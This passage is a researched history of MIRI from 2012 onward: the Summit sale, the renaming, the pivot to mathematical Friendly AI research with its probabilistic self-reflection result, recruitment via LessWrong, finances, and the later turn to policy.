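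CFAR also inherited the question of whether the training worked. In the discussion of the December video, a reader had complained that the institute kept finding excuses not to publish statistics on its 2011 camps and seemed to offer the participants' improved clothes as proof of success.

Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was somewhat behind on its other goals, largely because it had put so much into CFAR. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge, and supporters were anxious for the institute to move from movement-building to research. Muehlhauser said he had been fighting for that change since his appointment, and he considered moving rationality work to CFAR a substantial part of it.

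### Later judgments

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and went to work for GiveWell. In 2016 Karnofsky published an account of how his views had changed, giving the risks of advanced AI much more weight than he had in 2012. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work on less conventional causes, gave MIRI $500,000 that year. It stated strong reservations about MIRI's technical research, so the grant was far from a full reversal of Karnofsky's earlier verdict. However, the grant was about as large as the institute's entire annual spending in 2011, when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

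## The sale of the Summit, the new name and the turn to mathematics

CFAR had taken over the institute's rationality training by the middle of 2012. On 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, along with the web address singularity.org and the "Singularity Institute" brand, the name the institute had used since 2000. The institute would continue under a new name, which it had not yet chosen, and would help to produce some of the later Summits.

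### The Summit and its price

The first Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. From 2009 the conference alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the Summit had about 25 speakers over two days and regularly drew more than 800 people. In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute proposed finding corporate sponsors for the event and perhaps expanding it abroad, for example to Australia.

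Singularity University asked to buy the Summit a few months later, and the deal took a year to close. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser gave Michael Vassar much of the credit for making the conference worth buying. He called the sale the nonprofit equivalent of a "successful exit", start-up investors' term for selling a company.

Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, welcomed the sale. Timelines quotes his comment that the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and suited Singularity University better. The 2012 program supports his view, since it included talks on personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence. But the Summit also attracted people who were trying to build general AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, both spoke in 2010, and Yudkowsky was less likely to meet such people in person through a blog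 about rationality.

Neither side announced a price, and the summaries of the institute's tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* do not give one. Their line for sales of assets shows nothing in 2010 or 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. If all of that came from the deal, the institute received just under $700,000. This is only a rough guess, because the summaries don't identify the assets. The same line also shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, when the institute had no conference left to sell, so it evidently covers other things too.

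The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and asked donors to keep paying its running costs. Its revenue from program services, presumably mostly Summit tickets, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013.

Singularity University planned to expand the Summit to cover everything the university taught, including energy, nanotechnology and design. In April 2013 the institute still described itself as a co-producer, though it said the role took little effort. Its page on the Summit lists no talks after 2012, and Timelines reports that Singularity University did not continue the original tradition. Timelines describes EA Global as a partial successor. EA Global is the conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Amy Willey Labenz, who had organized the last three Summits for the institute, organized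 EA Global in some years.

### Choosing a general name

The sale obliged the institute to change its name, which Yudkowsky had been considering since at least 2009. On 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser had said the previous December that the meaning of the word "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organizations.

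The new name gives little idea of what the institute does, and MIRI presented this as an advantage. In its market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organization's work can change. MIRI pointed out that universities had learned to prefer general names, such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. MIRI now wanted to hire mathematicians, so it made sense to ask how they would feel about having the name on their résumés.

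Most LessWrong readers who commented approved. One thought "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. Another had found that people in the pub who knew the word would answer "ah, Kurzweil!" A third said that nearly everyone unfamiliar with the two organizations mixed them up, including almost every journalist. One reader disliked the change but suspected that the dislike was nostalgia. Another suggested, as a test, imagining that the institute had always been MIRI and had just decided to become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Another commenter did not find the new name especially inspiring but could not think of a better one.

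One reader looked up "Miri" and found an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disaster has killed most of a planet's population. The surviving children believe they are immune, and the crew has to persuade them that the threat is real. Someone from the institute replied that nobody there had known the plot.

The institute moved its website to intelligence.org in February after failing to get miri.org. For a few months singularity.org redirected visitors to the new site, but by August Singularity University was running singularity.org.

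### Why mathematics

The new name was the most visible part of a shift toward research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the organization had spent twelve years mainly on movement-building, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs. He wrote that it could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because its community was large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford to hire them.

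The community was supplying money. Eight donors offered to match up to $115,000 in gifts that winter, and the drive raised the full $230,000. One was Michael Blume, the former fellow who had left his doctorate hoping to earn enough to support others' work. Another was Mihály Bárász, a Google employee who had just taken part in the institute's first mathematics workshop.

Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March 2013 and consulted more than twenty outside advisors. MIRI published the resulting strategy in April (MIRI 2013). It planned to do less public outreach, partly because it was unclear how much good more outreach would do. Two university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were also presenting the subject to the public and had prestige that MIRI could not match.

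MIRI divided its research into three kinds. Expository research meant explaining existing ideas clearly, and MIRI thought that enough had been written or was on the way, including a book on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom. Strategic research was about how technology would develop and what people could do about it now. MIRI still valued this, but very few people could do it well, and much of what they knew had never been written down. The third kind was Friendly AI research, which MIRI split into philosophy and mathematics. It classed a problem as philosophical if it was still too confusing to state precisely, such as working out what humans would value on reflection, and as mathematical if an outsider could start on it at once.

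This last point was the most important. Strategic work depended on assumptions that other academics might reject, whereas a mathematician could take an interest in a clear problem without caring about AI risk. MIRI had recent evidence for this. Tim Gowers, the Cambridge mathematician whose Polymath Project Muehlhauser had admired in 2011, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of it going online.

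These are good reasons to expect mathematics to attract mathematicians, but much weaker reasons to expect it to make AI safer. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would in time become mathematical ones, as questions about information and probability had, but that hope could not show that the problems it could already state mathematically were the important ones. Muehlhauser later wrote on LessWrong that he doubted MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. One of his reasons for the change was that technical research was better at attracting the world's most brilliant young people, which would make the mathematics partly another way to recruit.

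### The first workshop

The workshop that encouraged MIRI most took place in Berkeley in November 2012, before the sale closed. Yudkowsky, Bárász, Marcello Herreshoff and Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on one problem for a week. The December newsletter gives the dates as 11 to 17 November, while MIRI's *March Newsletter* and Timelines give the last day as the 18th. The later date may include an extra day of work. Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent the week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work, and that a day after the workshop should have ended, they found one that might.

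The problem came from the old plan for a self-improving AI. Before such an AI rewrites itself, it should check that it can trust its successor, and the most obvious way is to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies roughly that a consistent system of mathematics can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. If each AI required such a proof, each new version would have to reason with weaker mathematics than the last.

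Christiano's idea started from a related limit, which Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. No sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a second, richer language, or by calling some sentences neither true nor false. The first approach needs an endless series of languages, and the second leaves many useful sentences without a truth value along with the paradoxes.

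The group replaced truth with probability. Suppose a function P gives every sentence φ of a language a probability between 0 and 1. P must be coherent, so it gives 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and the probability of φ equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". The language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can be about their own probabilities. The reflection principle requires P to be right about itself, in the following sense. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

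if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The quotation marks show that the inner φ is a name for the sentence. In words, if P assigns a sentence a probability between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Let G be the sentence "P assigns G a probability below 1/2". If P assigned G a probability above 1/2, the principle would require P to assign probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is above 1/2. That statement implies that G is false, so P would have to assign G probability 0, which is a contradiction. If P assigned G a probability below 1/2, the principle would require P to assign probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is below 1/2. That statement is G itself, so this is also a contradiction. P must therefore assign G a probability of exactly 1/2.

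There is no contradiction at 1/2, because the principle only applies to ranges with some width. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability of G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 1/2. It assigns probability 1/2 to the claim that the value is below 1/2, which is G itself. A stricter principle that worked in both directions would fail because, for the sentence "my probability is below 1", it would require the probability to be below 1 if and only if it equaled 1.

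The group still had to show that a suitable P exists. Each coherent P has a collection of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to the correct ranges for P's probabilities. A fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that at least one P belongs to its own collection and so satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem gives no method for calculating that P, so no computer could use the result as it stood.

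Another limit matters more for a self-improving AI. A function can satisfy the reflection principle, but it cannot assign certainty to the general statement that it does without contradiction. An AI would look for this kind of confidence when checking its successor. Yudkowsky wrote when the draft came out in March 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem remained. The group had found a way around one famous limit on what a language can express, but only a possible route to safe self-modification.

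### Readers as reviewers

Yudkowsky asked for comments on the draft at LessWrong. One reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed, because a missing mark made it refer to the wrong language. The proof did establish the stronger claim, and the team promised a corrected version. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, suggested a cleaner proof of one step, which Christiano adopted. A skeptic who had never expected the institute to produce anything scientifically noteworthy was "positively impressed", but still unsure that the work had anything to do with AI safety.

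Muehlhauser had promised this kind of public scrutiny when he argued that the institute could do without journals. Outside LessWrong, MIRI's first result drew some of the attention it had wanted from mathematicians. The mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft on his blog, and Christiano presented the result at Harvard in October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

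### How far the pivot went in 2013

MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. The first, from 3 to 24 April, brought Yudkowsky together with eleven visiting researchers. Halfway through, MIRI threw a party in San Francisco to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics institute. One of the visitors told the roughly fifty guests about the problem of an AI trusting its successor. Week-long workshops followed in July and September.

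MIRI expected most of the workshops to have four to eight participants and to cost about $5,000 each, and it preferred to try several formats before hiring anyone permanently. Meanwhile, it shed the staff who had worked on its earlier programs. Willey Labenz left after the sale and a move to Michigan, and the media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January. In April, Muehlhauser announced in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that MIRI no longer needed a full-time executive assistant.

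MIRI's accounts show that in its first year the pivot mostly meant stopping other work. Total spending fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, and spending on non-executive salaries fell from $188,729 to $80,257. MIRI took in about $1 million more than it spent in 2013 and finished the year with net assets of $1.78 million, two and a half times its annual spending. Some of this money was in the fund for a Friendly AI team, and MIRI may have received much of it late in the year. Still, Muehlhauser had written in April that lack of money was part of the reason for not hiring, and by December that reason was much weaker. Spending on non-executive salaries then tripled in 2014, to $253,532.

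MIRI continued some of its work outside mathematics. Carl Shulman, one of its two staff researchers, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky spent most of the first three months on it. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers written for journals, on subjects including embryo selection and arms races in AI, as well as four chapters in an academic book. MIRI also published 19 interviews that year and 56 in 2014, mostly with outside experts, before deciding that the interviews were bringing diminishing returns.

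### LessWrong without a new owner

When MIRI announced its new name, it said it could concentrate on research because CFAR had taken over its rationality work and Singularity University had taken over the Summit. MIRI did not say who would take over LessWrong, although Muehlhauser had listed both the site and the Summit as movement-building only weeks before. Trike Apps, the software company that had built LessWrong, kept it running. In 2017 a new team led by Oliver Habryka began to replace the site with a rewritten version, and that team later became the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure.

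MIRI continued to find researchers through LessWrong. The institute's 2012 list of original research from the site included Fallenstein's posts on logical uncertainty, the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. The newsletter containing that list also named Fallenstein as a research associate, and ProPublica's summaries still show Fallenstein on MIRI's staff in 2024. Early in 2013, Louie Helm listed courses for people who wanted to work on MIRI's problems. By the following February, a LessWrong post had reviewed a linear algebra textbook from the course list.

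Nate Soares is the best-known recruit of this period. Late in 2013, as the LessWrong user So8res, he posted a *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* (2013), because explaining things helped him learn them. He wrote it for an imaginary copy of himself who had not read the paper. He pointed out probable typos and admitted that he was still studying the topology he needed to follow the proof that a suitable P exists. Readers tried and failed to show from the paper's three rules for coherence that "p and q" must have the same probability as "q and p", and Soares updated the post to say that he now doubted the rules were sufficient.

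Soares's next walkthrough covered MIRI's paper on self-modifying AI, and in 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. The posts do not show how he first heard of MIRI, so he may not have needed LessWrong to find it. But the site still let a possible recruit demonstrate in public how quickly he learned and how he took correction, which was much better evidence than the single email Salamon had asked for in 2009. MIRI was now looking for a narrower group of people, and it still found some of them on LessWrong.

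### Back to the public

MIRI kept technical research at the center of its work for about a decade, until its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a turn toward policy and public outreach in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. One reader welcomed the change, agreeing that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time given how quickly AI was advancing, and concluding that the advance had to slow down. But the reader worried that MIRI had hired its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving the problem, and that campaigning might need quite different skills. MIRI had also needed different skills when it turned to mathematics in 2013, and it let its media director go.

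By 2024 MIRI was much larger and was living on its savings. It spent $6.5 million that year and took in $1.5 million. It could afford this because it had taken in $25.6 million in 2021, when one of its largest gifts came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists this investor among its top donors. Contributions in 2024 came to $595,907, less than the $664,211 it had received in 2011, when Muehlhauser became executive director.

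In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.
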